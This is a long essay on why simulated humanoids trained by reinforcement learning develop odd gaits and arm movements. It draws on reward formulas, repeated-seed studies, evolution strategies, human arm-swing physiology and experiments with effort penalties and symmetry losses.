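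The torque penalty doesn't estimate the energy a person uses to move their arms, which researchers can measure by oxygen consumption. A muscle and a simulated motor use energy differently, and the designer chooses the penalty's weight of 0.02 or 0.1.

### How moving the arms can help

Swinging the arms helps a running body counter the twist produced by its legs. As one leg swings forwards and the other back, they tend to twist the body about its vertical axis. While a foot is on the ground, friction can resist the twist. When both feet are in the air, nothing outside the body can resist it except the air, which has almost no effect. The body's total angular momentum, the rotational counterpart of ordinary momentum, then stays constant. If the legs gain some in one direction, the rest of the body has to gain the same amount in the other, either by turning the torso or by swinging the arms.

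A rough calculation shows that the arms are well suited to this. The contribution of a limb to the twist is approximately

mass × distance from the midline × forward speed relative to the torso

In the 2021 body, again assuming the density of water, a leg weighs about 8.6 kilograms and its centre of mass is about 9 centimetres from the midline. An arm in the neutral pose weighs a third as much, but its centre of mass is about 25 centimetres out. Multiplying mass by distance gives 0.80 kilogram-metres for a leg and 0.71 for an arm. The arms could therefore cancel the twist from the legs by moving slightly faster than the legs in the opposite direction. If they were stretched out sideways, they would be further from the midline and could cancel the twist with a slower swing.

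Many arm movements other than the familiar human swing would work equally well. Both arms can share the job, or one arm can do most of it with a big swing while the other stays still. An arm can swing low beside the hip or high beside the head. To cancel the rotation from the legs about all three axes, the six arm joints have to satisfy three equations at each moment. In general, this leaves three directions in which the joint speeds can vary without changing the result. These alternatives differ in effort, but going from limp arms to full effort changes the reward by only 0.12 points under DeepMind's formula. The reward can therefore favour using the arms for balance without favouring any particular way of doing it.

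This is an argument from mechanics. Heess and colleagues did not measure angular momentum, so we don't know whether their humanoids used their arms this way. Humanoids can also manage without their arms, by turning the torso or letting the feet absorb the twist.

Arm movement may also exploit errors in the simulation. A simulator calculates motion in small time steps, and the errors this creates can add energy that a real body wouldn't have. Tassa and colleagues point out that learning programs are good at finding and exploiting such instabilities. Rapidly shaking a light limb seems like a plausible way to do so, though I know of no evidence that these humanoids did.

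### Useful, harmless and slightly costly movement

Compared with calmer arms, an arm movement can raise the score, leave it practically unchanged, or lower it slightly. It raises the score when the speed it adds or the falls it prevents outweigh the penalty for moving. A limp arm or one held in the air makes practically no difference. A movement that lowers the score remains if training has not produced a calmer one.

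Movement that is only slightly penalized can persist for a long time, partly because of the shape of the penalty. Under DeepMind's formula, reducing one motor's command from 1.0 to 0.9 saves 0.0038 points per step, but reducing it from 0.2 to 0.1 saves only 0.0006. The gain from calming the arm therefore shrinks as the arm gets calmer. A heavier penalty would increase the gain but would also penalize leg effort more, so its effect on the gait would have to be tested.

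The gain from calming the arms is also hard to detect among much larger differences in score. Mania and colleagues found that the rewards they collected on Humanoid varied increasingly as training went on, because small changes to a high-scoring policy could make the body fall early. If the arm commands on the standard Humanoid swing smoothly between −0.2 and 0.2, half of the permitted range, the penalty is 12 points per episode. A fall halfway through an episode at 4 m/s loses about 5,000 points. Calming the arms would therefore not be worthwhile if it caused one more such fall in every 400 episodes. With SAC, the bonus for randomness also counteracts the torque penalty, so the best solution during training can include some wasted arm effort.

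An arm swing that begins as an accident may become useful once the legs and torso have adapted to it. Locking the arms after training would then make the humanoid stumble, although one trained with locked arms from the start might run just as fast. This test shows only whether that particular gait depends on the arms, so a researcher would have to retrain the humanoid without them to find out whether running requires them.

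We can tell from the formulas which movements earn reward, but not which gait a humanoid will learn. DeepMind's formula gives a gait and its mirror image the same score, so chance determines which of the two a humanoid learns. Training with that formula produced both the odd gaits and the ones the researchers found pleasing to watch.

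## What repeated training runs show

Training the same humanoid many times, changing only the random seed, helps distinguish between two explanations for odd gaits, local optima and redundancy. Heess and colleagues found signs of both in their humanoids but did not say how common each was.

Their reward also made similar scores likely, because a graceful runner and a clumsy one could both reach its speed cap. The larger studies of repeated runs used the standard Humanoid task, which has no cap, so a slower gait earns less reward.

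### Walking sideways and backwards

Salimans and colleagues got unusual gaits from their evolution strategy, including sideways and backward walking, that they never got from TRPO. They attributed this to a difference in exploration, which is plausible given the arithmetic of the noise.

Suppose exploration adds a random nudge of typical size s to the torque at one hip. In TRPO, the nudges at each time step are independent and partly cancel, so their average over the 67 steps in a second is typically s/√67, or about an eighth of s. In an evolution strategy, the altered network gives the hip the same nudge whenever the body is in the same situation, such as the same point in every stride, so the nudges add up.

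To walk sideways, a humanoid that starts facing along the track has to turn about 90 degrees and then step across its own legs. Torques that change at random every 0.015 seconds will rarely turn the body that far. But a copy of the policy with altered parameters might twist the body slightly at every step, so that it faces sideways after ten steps. If the humanoid keeps moving along the track, its total reward is fairly high, and the update shifts the parameters towards those of that copy.

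The two methods also treat delayed rewards differently. Algorithms such as TRPO usually discount future rewards, multiplying one that arrives k steps later by γᵏ. With the common setting γ = 0.99, a reward 300 steps later, or 4.5 seconds, counts for 5 per cent of its value. A clumsy turn that brings reward several seconds later therefore gets little credit. Evolution strategies can use the total reward for the episode, in which late rewards count in full. Salimans and colleagues show that the noise in a simple action-based gradient estimate grows almost in proportion to the length of the episode, whereas the corresponding noise in the evolution strategies estimate does not.

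This explains how parameter noise could produce such gaits, but it doesn't rule out action noise producing them too. If one TRPO run in ten ended in sideways or backward walking, a set of six runs would more likely than not include no examples, and Salimans and colleagues don't say how many TRPO humanoids they watched. DeepMind also trained its humanoids with action noise, and one of those in the video hops sideways. Parameter noise probably makes these gaits more common, but it isn't necessary for them.

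### One hundred seeds

Mania, Guy and Recht's random search is simple enough to repeat on a much larger scale. Their policy has no neural network. It multiplies the sensor readings, each rescaled to have a similar spread, by a table of numbers M to get the motor commands:

u = Mx

The version of Humanoid they used had 376 sensor readings and 17 motors, so M contains 6,392 numbers, all of which start at zero. In each round, the program draws N random tables δₖ and runs one episode with a little of δₖ added to M and another with the same amount subtracted. It then updates

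M ← M + (α / Nσ_R) · Σ (rₖ⁺ − rₖ⁻) δₖ

where rₖ⁺ and rₖ⁻ are the total rewards of the two episodes, α is the step size and σ_R is the standard deviation of all the rewards in that round. Dividing by σ_R keeps the updates from growing too large late in training, when the rewards vary most. Rescaling the sensor readings turned out to be essential, because without it the method could not learn Humanoid at all.

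The best of these policies averaged about 11,600 points per episode, the highest result reported at the time, according to Mania and colleagues. After tuning the settings on three seeds, they trained with the same settings on each of 100 new, randomly chosen seeds.

The results varied a lot. On a 48-processor machine, the fastest tenth of the runs reached an average of 6,000 points within 10 minutes and half did so within 21 minutes, but a quarter took more than 45 minutes. Mania and colleagues distinguish random seeds that lead to a high score, given enough training, from those that lead to a local optimum. On the seeds that trained slowly, they saw gaits such as hopping on one leg, walking backwards and moving in a swirl.

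In *Simple random search of static linear policies is competitive for reinforcement learning*, the conference version of the study, Mania, Guy and Recht write that they measured how often the method finds suboptimal gaits. The main text gives a success rate of about 70 per cent on Humanoid but does not divide the remaining runs into hoppers, backward walkers and swirlers. In a blog post about the work, Recht writes that almost a quarter of the runs were slow and found "rather peculiar gaits".

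With 100 seeds, an estimated share of one quarter is uncertain by roughly eight percentage points either way. Many researchers at the time used three seeds, which give far less information. If a quarter of seeds are slow, three seeds will include no slow ones 42 per cent of the time, and a researcher could easily conclude that the method always works.

The study also shows that peculiar gaits don't depend on complex neural networks. Policies consisting of a single matrix multiplication, with no memory or hidden layers, produced all of them.

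The link with slow training favours the local optimum explanation, at least for these three gaits. But slow training doesn't necessarily lead to a low final score, and some of the slow runs might have caught up later without changing their gaits.

### Standing still for 5,000 points

Before Mania and colleagues could study walking, they had to deal with a worse local optimum, standing still. Humanoid gives a survival bonus of 5 points per step, so standing still for a full episode of 1,000 steps scores 5,000 points, minus a small penalty for the effort of staying upright. Toppling forwards at the very end scores slightly more.

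By comparison, a humanoid that walks at 1 m/s and falls after 200 steps earns 6.25 points per step before deductions, or 1,250 in total, at the rates in Gymnasium's current formula. It would have to stay up for 800 steps to match the humanoid that does nothing. Random search therefore got stuck at standing still, because almost any attempt to walk led to an early fall and a much lower total reward.

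The researchers subtracted the bonus during training and added it back when reporting scores. Standing still then scored slightly below zero, while the beginner's 200 steps scored 250 points. Random search probably avoided the opposite failure, falling over at once, because its table starts at zero, so the first policies use almost no torque and incur almost no penalty.

Mania and colleagues suspect that the designers included the bonus to help policies with random actions, which never stand perfectly still. That would explain why the same bonus can help PPO or TRPO but trap random search in policies that stand still. The bonus can't be the main cause of odd gaits, though, since random search found plenty of them without it.

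The bonus also affects what it means to "solve" the task. Researchers had used thresholds of 2,500 and 5,280 points, and a humanoid can reach the first by standing still for half an episode. Mania and colleagues used 6,000, as Salimans and colleagues had. Even at that threshold, 5,000 points can come from not falling, and the other 1,000 require moving forward only about 12 metres in 15 seconds, or 0.8 m/s, a slow walk.

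Recht's post includes clips of four gaits that reach 6,000 points and look unrealistic. The four may not be equally good solutions, because the threshold is so low that gaits of very different quality can reach it.

The best policy scored 11,600 points, which at the current rate for speed corresponds to at least 79 metres in 15 seconds, or about 5.3 m/s, a good running pace for a person. Recht nevertheless calls its gait "very goofy". This was the highest score anyone had reported on the task, so odd gaits do not only come from poor training runs. Nobody knows the maximum score on Humanoid, so this gait could still be a local optimum, and a more natural and even faster one might exist.

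### A better gait that still looks odd

A later experiment gives direct evidence that ordinary runs miss better gaits. In *Neuroevolution of Humanoids that Walk Further and Faster with Robust Gaits*, Jackson and Channon rebuilt the evolution strategy of Salimans and colleagues and trained 20 humanoids under each of several conditions. Under the ordinary rules, many of the humanoids shuffled, sliding along the floor with small foot movements. They say the penalty for hard impacts prevented hopping, although random search had found one-legged hopping on the same version of the task.

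In another condition, they also ended an episode when the humanoid's torso was no longer over its feet. The torso's centre of mass had to stay above a circle centred midway between the feet, with a radius of 0.75 times the distance from that midpoint to either foot. Median speed and median distance both more than doubled. According to the rank statistic the researchers report, a random run with the stricter rule is faster than a random run without it about 76 per cent of the time.

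The stricter rule ends some episodes sooner but adds no reward, so any gait that satisfies it would score the same under the ordinary rules. The faster gaits were therefore also possible in the ordinary runs. They would probably have scored higher, since the typical run in both conditions lasted the full 1,000 steps and the penalty for effort is small compared with the reward for speed. So the typical shuffling run failed to find a better gait, and redundancy alone can't explain the shuffling.

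In the high-scoring example that Jackson and Channon show, the humanoid drags itself along on one leg and pumps one arm, which they had never seen under the ordinary rules. They believe, from how the movement looks, that the arm provides momentum, but they did not lock the arm to check. The example shows that escaping one local optimum doesn't necessarily lead to a human-looking gait.

### Do odd gaits need inaccurate physics?

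Recht also attributes the high scores to the benchmarks being easy, partly because MuJoCo is an imperfect simulator. When a real foot lands, the force from the ground appears abruptly, which is much of what makes walking hard to control. MuJoCo smooths out these contacts to run fast. A policy could learn a gait that depends on the smoothing and would fail on a real robot. Mania and colleagues raise the same concern about comparing algorithms, since one might outperform others by exploiting peculiarities of the simulator.

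Inaccurate contacts in the simulator may have made some of these gaits faster or more stable than they would be in reality, which is a reason to treat the scores with caution. Contact errors are a weaker explanation of why the gaits look odd, because the gaits are physically possible. People can hop on one leg, walk backwards or sideways, and spin as they go. They rarely travel that way because it's slow, tiring or uncomfortable, but training does little to penalize the simulated humanoid for effort or discomfort.

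Training in the same simulator also produced the gaits that DeepMind's researchers found pleasing to watch. The simulator's inaccuracies were present in every run, so by themselves they can't explain why one seed led to a tidy gait and another to a strange one. They could increase the reward a strange gait earned in the runs that happened to find it.

Shuffling is the best candidate for such an effect, because a humanoid that slides its feet along the floor depends at every step on friction and contact forces, which the simulator approximates. Waving arms are a poor candidate because they touch nothing. Smoother contacts could affect them only indirectly, for example by making balance so easy that a humanoid could make useless arm movements without falling.

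Replaying the same policies in a more accurate simulator would test whether Recht's criticism applies to the gaits as well as to the scores. It would apply if the humanoids with odd gaits fell over and those with normal gaits didn't. Recht shows the gaits only in MuJoCo and says the best one "might not work in reality".

### Gaits that tolerate mistakes

Evolution strategies also differ from other methods in what they optimise. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, point out that an evolution strategy does not look for the parameters θ with the highest reward F(θ). It maximises

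J(θ) = average of F(θ + σε)

over all the random changes ε, where σ is the size of the changes. What counts is how well the whole cloud of altered policies around θ performs.

A fast gait might score 8,000 points but drop to 2,000 in half of the altered copies, while a slower one scores 6,000 and stays near 5,500 in all of them. The fast gait then averages 5,000 across its copies and the slow one about 5,500, so the evolution strategy favors the slow one. A method that scored only the unaltered policies would favor the fast one.

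Lehman and colleagues tested how much of their score Humanoid policies keep when their parameters are randomly altered. They took ten policies each from an evolution strategy, TRPO and a genetic algorithm, which copies the best policies with random mutations. All had been trained to score about 6,000. For each policy, they made 1,000 altered copies, ran every copy 100 times, and divided the median copy's score by the original's. The policies from the evolution strategy kept significantly more of their score than the others. Those from TRPO came second, even though TRPO never alters parameters at random during training.

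Simpler experiments by the same team show how the size of an evolution strategy's random changes affects where the search gets stuck. They used artificial landscapes with two parameters, where height represents the score. On a slope covered with small peaks, or local optima, a search with large changes passed over the peaks and reached the top. With medium changes it jumped from peak to peak and got stuck on the last one, and with tiny changes it stayed on the first. On a ridge that narrowed as it rose, small changes let the search climb further than large ones, which kept it low down because too many altered copies fell off the sides.

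An evolution strategy can therefore escape some local optima and still miss a high-scoring gait that requires precise control. The algorithm might settle on a wide, low shuffle because that gait tolerates errors, even if a human-like stride would be faster. Neither of the two usual explanations would cover this case, because the shuffle would score lower than the stride but still be the best solution to the problem the algorithm is actually solving. Lehman and colleagues did not compare the gaits, so it is unknown whether error-tolerant policies look stranger.

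### Why the arms?

These studies describe legs and direction of travel in much more detail than arms. The pumping arm is the only arm movement any of them describes as part of a gait. A study of many seeds can establish how often a gait appears and how well it scores, but a description like "hops on one leg" doesn't specify the position of the arms.

The update rule for random search suggests one way arms could start moving for no reason. Suppose the right elbow has no effect on the reward. The difference between rₖ⁺ and rₖ⁻ then depends on the rest of the body, but the update multiplies that difference by all of δₖ, including the random changes to the elbow's weights. If a change to the legs makes the humanoid faster, the update also shifts the elbow's weights in the random direction that was tried at the same time. These accidental shifts average to zero but rarely cancel exactly, so the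 elbow's weights drift away from zero, typically by a distance that grows with the square root of the number of updates.

The command to the elbow is the product of the policy's weights and the sensor readings, many of which rise and fall with each stride. The elbow would therefore begin to swing in time with the legs, in an arbitrary pattern. Only the small torque penalty would discourage the swinging. This is one way that redundancy in the reward could lead to visible flailing.

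The argument follows from the formula, but Mania and colleagues did not measure how large the drift is. Other methods may limit it. For example, Salimans and colleagues shrink all the parameters slightly during training, which should limit drift in any that don't affect the reward.

Random noise in a trained humanoid's actions can also make its limbs flail. Jackson and Channon added noise to the motor commands of four trained walkers. Three made wider movements and flailed their limbs more, while the one that pumped its arm mainly bent its back further. A video recorded with exploration noise still on could therefore show more flailing than the policy has learned.

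Flailing or raised arms would be hard to explain even if a study recorded them for every seed. Runs with different seeds differ in their whole gait, so a humanoid with raised arms might also take shorter steps or lean further forward, and any of these could account for its score. To find out how the arms affect the score, researchers have to change only the arms and repeat the comparison over enough seeds that one lucky run doesn't decide the result.

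## What arm movement costs people

Physiologists have run this kind of experiment on people. A volunteer walks or runs on a treadmill at a fixed speed, first normally and then with the arms in another position. Researchers analyse the exhaled air to find how much oxygen the body uses, which shows how much energy it spends (the metabolic cost). In one such study, running with the hands on the head took 13 per cent more energy than running normally. Part of the increase comes from holding the arms up, and part from losing the arm swing.

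### Walking without the usual swing

Collins, Adamczyk and Kuo (2009) began with a computer model of a walking body with arms. Models of this type have no motors and usually walk down a gentle slope, so gravity supplies the energy. Theirs walked much like a person, according to India Environment Portal's *The way you swing*. This shows that the familiar arm swing can arise without muscles to drive it, though it doesn't prove that people swing their arms without effort.

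The team then asked ten people to walk in four ways. Compared with normal walking, their metabolic rate rose by 7 per cent when the researchers bound their arms to their sides and by 12 per cent when they voluntarily held their arms still. It rose by 26 per cent with an anti-normal swing, in which each arm goes forward with the leg on the same side. The arms didn't swing when bound or held, so the difference of five percentage points between those two conditions probably comes from the effort of holding the arms still.

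Medical Xpress' *Out on a limb* (2009) reports that the shoulder muscles use less energy in an anti-normal swing, even though the whole body uses about a quarter more, so the extra energy must go to other muscles. The likely reason is the vertical ground moment, the twisting force between the foot and the floor about the body's vertical axis. It rose by 63 per cent when people held their arms still. In an anti-normal swing, the arms add to the twist from the legs instead of cancelling it, and the legs and trunk presumably have to work harder to resist it.

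*Effects of suppressing arm swing on kinematics, kinetics, and energetics* also reports that walking without arm swing took more energy, though on average less than 10 per cent more. Eight adults walked with and without arm swing at matched speeds and stride lengths. Their joints moved almost identically in both conditions, and the vertical ground moment changed more than anything else the researchers measured.

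Researchers disagree about whether twisting explains the extra energy people use when they walk with their arms still. *The effects of arm swing amplitude and lower-limb asymmetry on gait stability* cites an experiment in which supporting walkers from the side reduced this extra energy use, which suggests they had been spending energy on balance. But a support that steadies the body sideways may also resist twisting, so the experiment doesn't clearly separate the two explanations.

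Flailing is more like exaggerated arm swing than like holding the arms still. In *Influence of arm swing on cost of transport during walking*, De Graaf, Hubert and colleagues (2019) had 12 people walk at 1.25 m/s with seven kinds of arm swing, including an anti-normal swing, restricted arms and three sizes of exaggerated swing. Bigger swings generally reduced the body's rotation about the vertical axis and the ground moment, though not consistently at the largest size. But energy use was lowest with a normal or slightly enlarged swing and rose with the biggest ones. A large swing can therefore reduce the body's rotation and still use more energy, because moving the arms takes work.

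### Do the legs swing the arms?

Normal arm movement takes little energy, which would be hard to explain if muscles had to drive every swing. In *Control and function of arm swing in human walking and running*, Pontzer, Holloway and colleagues (2009) tested the idea that the legs drive most of the swing. They compared the arms to a mass damper, a device for reducing vibration. In a tall building, the damper is a heavy weight on springs. When the building sways, the weight lags behind and moves out of step with it, which reduces the sway.

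A person's swinging legs twist the pelvis, and the spine passes the twist up to the shoulders like a spring. The arms lag behind because of their inertia, so they swing out of step with the legs, which limits how far the torso and head turn. The shoulder muscles mainly have to act as springs.

If the arms damp the torso's rotation, lighter arms should let the torso turn more and heavier arms should make it turn less. Ten people walked and ran in three conditions: normally, with their arms folded across the chest, and with a 1.2-kilogram weight above each elbow. Folding the arms brings their mass closer to the body's axis, which has a similar effect to making them lighter. At a running speed of 3 m/s, the shoulders turned through about 24 degrees normally, 36 degrees with folded arms and 17 degrees with the weights. Head rotation nearly doubled with folded arms, from 6 to 11 degrees. At walking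 speed, the shoulders turned about equally far in all three conditions, so the evidence for damping is much stronger for running than for walking.

The researchers also recorded electrical activity in the deltoid, the muscle that covers the shoulder. When people stood still and pumped their arms on purpose, the front and back of the muscle contracted alternately. During running, both parts nearly always contracted together, which stiffens the joint but doesn't drive the arm forward or back. In some people, the two parts alternated during walking.

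Pontzer and colleagues acknowledge that their electrodes covered only the deltoid, and that a muscle can do work while appearing to behave like a spring. Later research has given muscles a larger role. *The how and why of arm swing during human walking*, a review by Meyns, Bruijn and Duysens (2013), concluded that the swing is largely passive but that muscles actively contribute. *Control of Leg Movements Driven by EMG Activity of Shoulder Muscles* reports that some of this muscle activity continues even when the arm can't move, so part of it seems to be built into walking. The activity is weak, well below 5 per cent of the muscles' maximum even in fast walking, and is two to three times stronger in running than in ordinary walking.

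Two recent studies also find that arm swing in running is partly active. In *Active Arm Swing During Running Improves Rotational Stability of the Upper Body*, a simulated runner with muscles used less energy overall when it actively swung its arms. *Aristotle's arm-swing hypothesis* describes a single Olympic sprinter, whose arm swing was partly passive damping and partly actively controlled. One sprinter is weak evidence about people in general, and sprinters aren't trying to save energy. Still, the claim that the legs do all the work now looks too strong, at least for running.

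### Running with the hands on the head

*The metabolic cost of human running* (Arellano and Kram, 2014) reports the closest human equivalent to the raised arms in DeepMind's video. Thirteen experienced runners ran at 3 m/s for seven minutes at a time, once normally and once in each of three other arm positions. The table gives the changes from normal running. The energy figures exclude what the runners used while standing still.

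| Position of the hands | Energy use | Shoulder rotation | Pelvis rotation | Step frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the back, relaxed | +3% | +10% | +63% | +2.5% |
| Across the chest | +9% | +44% | +102% | +2.9% |
| On top of the head | +13% | +8% (not statistically significant) | +101% | +4.3% |

Arellano and Kram expected running without arm swing to take more energy, and they included a relaxed position with the hands behind the back because it gave them the best chance of disproving this. Holding the arms there takes little effort, so comparing it with normal running also gives the best estimate of how much energy the swing itself saves. The saving is small. Ten of the 13 runners used more energy with their hands behind their backs, and two used slightly less.

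Runners used more energy with their hands on their heads than with their arms across their chests, even though the pelvis turned about as much and the shoulders turned less. They also took quicker steps, but Arellano and Kram estimate that this accounts for less than one percentage point. The rest of the difference probably comes from the effort of holding the arms up.

Pontzer and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant change in energy use when people folded their arms. Arellano and Kram offer two reasons for the disagreement: Pontzer's team tested only six people, and they measured only oxygen. Arellano and Kram also measured carbon dioxide, which shows whether the body is burning fat or carbohydrate and so gives a more exact figure for energy use.

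The small sample explains Pontzer's result better than the use of oxygen measurements alone. When Arellano and Kram reanalysed their own data using only oxygen, the difference for hands behind the back was no longer statistically significant, but the difference for arms across the chest was still clear. Pontzer's team tested arms across the chest, so measuring only oxygen shouldn't have hidden the effect. For walking, Pontzer's averages were 0.13 millilitres of oxygen per kilogram per metre with folded arms and 0.12 without. With six people and figures rounded that much, the result is compatible with no penalty or with the 12 per cent penalty that Collins and colleagues found.

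The evidence is stronger that running with the hands on the head takes more energy. An earlier study of nine runners, which Arellano and Kram cite, found that this position raised total oxygen use by about 6 per cent. Arellano and Kram's own runners used about 11 per cent more on the same measure. The review *Is There an Economical Running Technique?* also concludes that hands on the head can make running less economical, while studies of the other two positions disagree. It found no evidence that runners can save energy by changing their natural arm movement.

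### How this compares with a simulated humanoid

A person who runs with hands on head uses 13 per cent more energy. Under DeepMind's 2017 formula, a humanoid that holds its hands in front of it at shoulder height loses less than 0.1 per cent of its reward. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of the energy spent on running and the second is a share of a score based mostly on speed.

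A fairer comparison is with the humanoid's total effort. Suppose the 15 motors that don't drive the arms typically run at half of their maximum command. Their squared commands then add up to 3.75, and holding the hands up adds about 0.13, or 3.5 per cent. That is about a quarter of the human figure, so relative to the legs, holding up the arms doesn't take vastly less effort than it does in people. The bigger difference is that total effort has little effect on the humanoid's reward. In this example, the entire torque penalty reduces the reward by only about 2 per cent.

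Even this comparison is loose, because a squared motor command doesn't measure metabolic energy. Pontzer and colleagues point out that a muscle uses energy whenever it contracts, even if it only holds a position or resists being stretched. When the front and back of a runner's deltoid pull against each other, both use energy although their torques partly cancel. A simulated hinge has a single motor, which can't pull against itself. Springs stiffen the shoulders of DeepMind's released humanoid without adding to the penalty, so the penalty leaves out the energy a person's muscles would use to do the same.

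The runners and a simulated humanoid also differ in how much they have practiced unusual arm positions. The runners had years of experience with a normal swing but only a few minutes with each of the other positions, so some of their extra energy use may have come from unfamiliarity and might shrink after months of practice in those positions. A humanoid that holds its arms overhead may have done so for most of its training, with its legs and torso adapting to the posture.

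These experiments are good evidence that the normal swing suits a human body. It takes little muscle activity, limits how far the torso turns, and uses less energy than most of the alternatives researchers have tried. But the experiments tested human bodies under ordinary conditions, and changing the mechanics can change the best way to use the arms. In *Using a simple rope-pulley system that mechanically couples the arms*, walkers could pull on ropes to help move their legs and the treadmill. Their arm muscles worked three to six times as hard as in normal walking, which would probably have looked wasteful to someone who saw only the arms, but their net energy use fell by 17 per cent because their legs had less to do.

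A simulated humanoid's body also differs from a person's in ways that could affect how its arms help it balance. A mass damper's effect depends on its weight, springs and friction, so if these differ from a person's, limp arms might swing too little, or at the wrong moment, to steady the torso. The standard Humanoid also has no motors at its ankles, which people use constantly to keep their balance, so it may have to rely more on its arms.

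## What changes when one condition is changed

Simulated humanoids differ from people in too many ways for a comparison between the two to show why a humanoid flails its arms. Researchers can get closer to the causes by changing one part of a simulation, training again and comparing the gaits. A much heavier penalty for effort may well reduce the flailing, provided that training gets past its clumsy early stages. But the gait that takes the least effort isn't always natural, and whether it is can depend on how researchers measure effort.

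### A heavier penalty for effort

The usual reward formulas penalize effort so lightly that wasted arm movement hardly matters. In *Learning Symmetric and Low-Energy Locomotion*, Yu, Turk and Liu (2018) explain that researchers generally keep this penalty low for fear of disrupting the main task. When they used a heavier penalty with ordinary PPO training, their simulated bodies typically learned to stand still or to fall over slowly.

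Their reward settings for a simplified biped, essentially a pair of legs, show why. At each step, the biped earned 4 points for staying up and lost 3 points for each metre per second by which it missed the target speed of 1 m/s. It also lost 0.4 times the overall size of its torques. Ignoring smaller terms for posture and drift, a biped that stands still earns about 1 point per step.

With a lighter penalty (0.1 instead of 0.4), PPO found a walk, but a jerky one with an average torque size of 5.96. That walk earns 3.4 points per step under the lighter penalty and only 1.6 under the heavier one. A biped that is still learning, and that walks this way but falls 60 per cent of the way through an episode, would therefore earn more than it would by standing still under the lighter penalty, but not under the heavier one. A smoother walk would earn far more than either standing still or walking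 jerkily, but the biped has to walk poorly first in order to learn it.

Yu and colleagues helped the simulated body at first. One simulated force holds the pelvis near the centre line, like a spring, and another pushes it towards the target speed. With this help, the body doesn't have to keep itself from falling sideways or propel itself, so it can learn to move with little torque. Within each episode, the help weakens every three seconds. Once the body can stay up for at least six seconds and earn 70 per cent of the reward it earned with full help, the program starts the next round with weaker help. By the end, the body trains without help, and the reward formula stays the same throughout.

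The result depends on the kind of help the body gets. In another attempt, the researchers put a wall on each side of the body and gradually moved the walls apart. The body learned to lean on a wall, leaned further as the gap widened, and eventually fell over.

With the helping forces at its pelvis, the biped learned to walk with an average torque size of 2.98, half that of the jerky walk. The two walks differed in both the penalty and the help. Yu and colleagues report no run with help and a light penalty, so it's unclear how much of the reduction came from the penalty.

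Yu and colleagues also trained a full humanoid with arms, using both the help and an extra term for symmetry. At 1.5 m/s, forwards or backwards, it mostly relaxed its arms and hardly swung them. At 5 m/s it swung them actively, which they attribute to balancing the angular momentum of the legs. Training used no recordings of people, and the reward had no term for arm position, so flailing is not inevitable without such a term.

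The penalty was large for this field. For the walking humanoid, it was about 1.9 points per step, against a survival bonus of 6. In the earlier example with DeepMind's formula, the whole torque penalty reduced the reward by only about 2 per cent. These comparisons depend on the size of the bonus, but that alone can't explain such a large difference.

### Treating left and right alike

The extra term is called a mirror-symmetry loss. The program takes the body's current state s, swaps left and right, and feeds the mirrored state to the policy. It then swaps left and right in the resulting torques and compares them with the torques for the original state. If π is the policy and M does the mirroring, the loss is

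L = Σ ||π(s) − M(π(M(s)))||²

summed over the states in a batch. Training minimises PPO's usual loss plus four times this one. The symmetry loss is not part of the reward, so a symmetrical stride earns no extra points.

The next comparison is cleaner because both versions had the same help and effort penalty. "Leg imbalance" is the difference between the two legs' average torques, divided by their mean.

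| Task | Torque size without the loss | Torque size with it | Leg imbalance without the loss | Leg imbalance with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biped, walking | 2.98 | 2.01 | 0.113 | 0.015 |
| Biped, running | 6.05 | 5.57 | 0.498 | 0.003 |
| Humanoid, walking | 7.84 | 6.20 | 0.069 | 0.008 |
| Humanoid, running | 18.56 | 17.10 | 0.039 | 0.014 |

The torques fell by 8 to 33 per cent, even though the symmetry loss adds nothing to the reward. If the bodies held their target speeds equally well in both versions, the less symmetrical policies had settled on gaits that scored lower than others they could have learned. This suggests that training got stuck in local optima, as Jackson and Channon's shuffling humanoids also suggested. However, Yu and colleagues give only one figure for each version, with no spread across seeds.

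A gait can be bad even when the legs move evenly. The jerky walk had a leg imbalance of 0.042, less than half that of the biped that had help but no symmetry loss. The measure also excludes the arms.

The symmetry loss allows some lopsided movement, because it penalizes a policy only when mirrored poses don't lead to mirrored torques. A policy that always hops on whichever leg is already on the ground meets this condition. Yu and colleagues wanted this flexibility, and their humanoid moved its left side more vigorously when it carried a 10-kilogram object in its right hand. The loss may discourage a humanoid from spinning one arm, but it has no direct effect on symmetrical oddities, such as holding both arms straight overhead.

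Other studies also found that symmetry helps training as well as appearance. *Symmetry Considerations for Learning Task Symmetric Robot Policies* (2024) summarises a comparison by Abdolhosseini and colleagues on walking characters. In many cases, a symmetry loss worked better than adding mirrored copies of the training data, and about as well as a specially built network. *An Adaptable Approach to Learn Realistic Legged Locomotion without Examples* (2021) combined symmetry with a reward for low energy use. Its simulated robots learned faster and had more stable gaits, but the paper's only evidence of realism is a video comparison.

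### Muscles, effort and pain

If odd gaits come from a body that lacks human muscles and discomfort, a more lifelike body should walk more naturally. Schumacher, Geijtenbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Natural and Robust Walking using Reinforcement Learning without Demonstrations*, tested this on four models with between 18 and 90 muscles. The reward was

r = speed − effort − pain

The speed term rises to 1 at 1.2 m/s, close to the speed at which people use the least energy per metre walked, and then stays flat. The effort term adds up the cube of each muscle's activity, sudden changes in the signals to the muscles, and the number of muscles that are more than 15 per cent active. The pain term covers mechanical load, specifically the torque with which a joint pushes past its limit and any force on the feet above 1.2 times body weight.

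In experiments by Schumacher and colleagues, as in those by Yu and colleagues, a strong effort penalty from the start made training collapse. Schumacher and colleagues suspect that the policy learns to send almost no signal to the muscles before it learns that moving is useful. They therefore delayed the penalty on muscle activity instead of helping the body. The penalty's weight starts at zero, rises once the model has walked well for a while, and falls when performance drops. Whenever the model has only just recovered from a drop, the program makes later changes to the weight smaller, so difficult models get a slower schedule.

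The researchers compared the gaits with people's by calculating the percentage of the stride during which average hip, knee and ankle angles were within one standard deviation of human data. The match was 67 per cent for a two-dimensional model with 18 muscles and 73 per cent for a three-dimensional one with 22. The two most detailed models scored lower, at 50 per cent with 90 muscles and 43 per cent with 80.

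The first two figures are better than they look. If human joint angles follow a bell curve, a typical person is within one standard deviation of the average only about 68 per cent of the time. The measure is also strict, because a small constant shift in an angle can lower the match a lot. However, the figures come from the most human-like policy across ten training seeds, and the researchers had used the same measure to choose the reward weights. A typical run would match less well.

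The pain terms were essential because, without them, a model could overextend its knees and let the joint limits hold its legs straight. This posture lowers the effort penalty by using less muscle, but it would be painful for a person.

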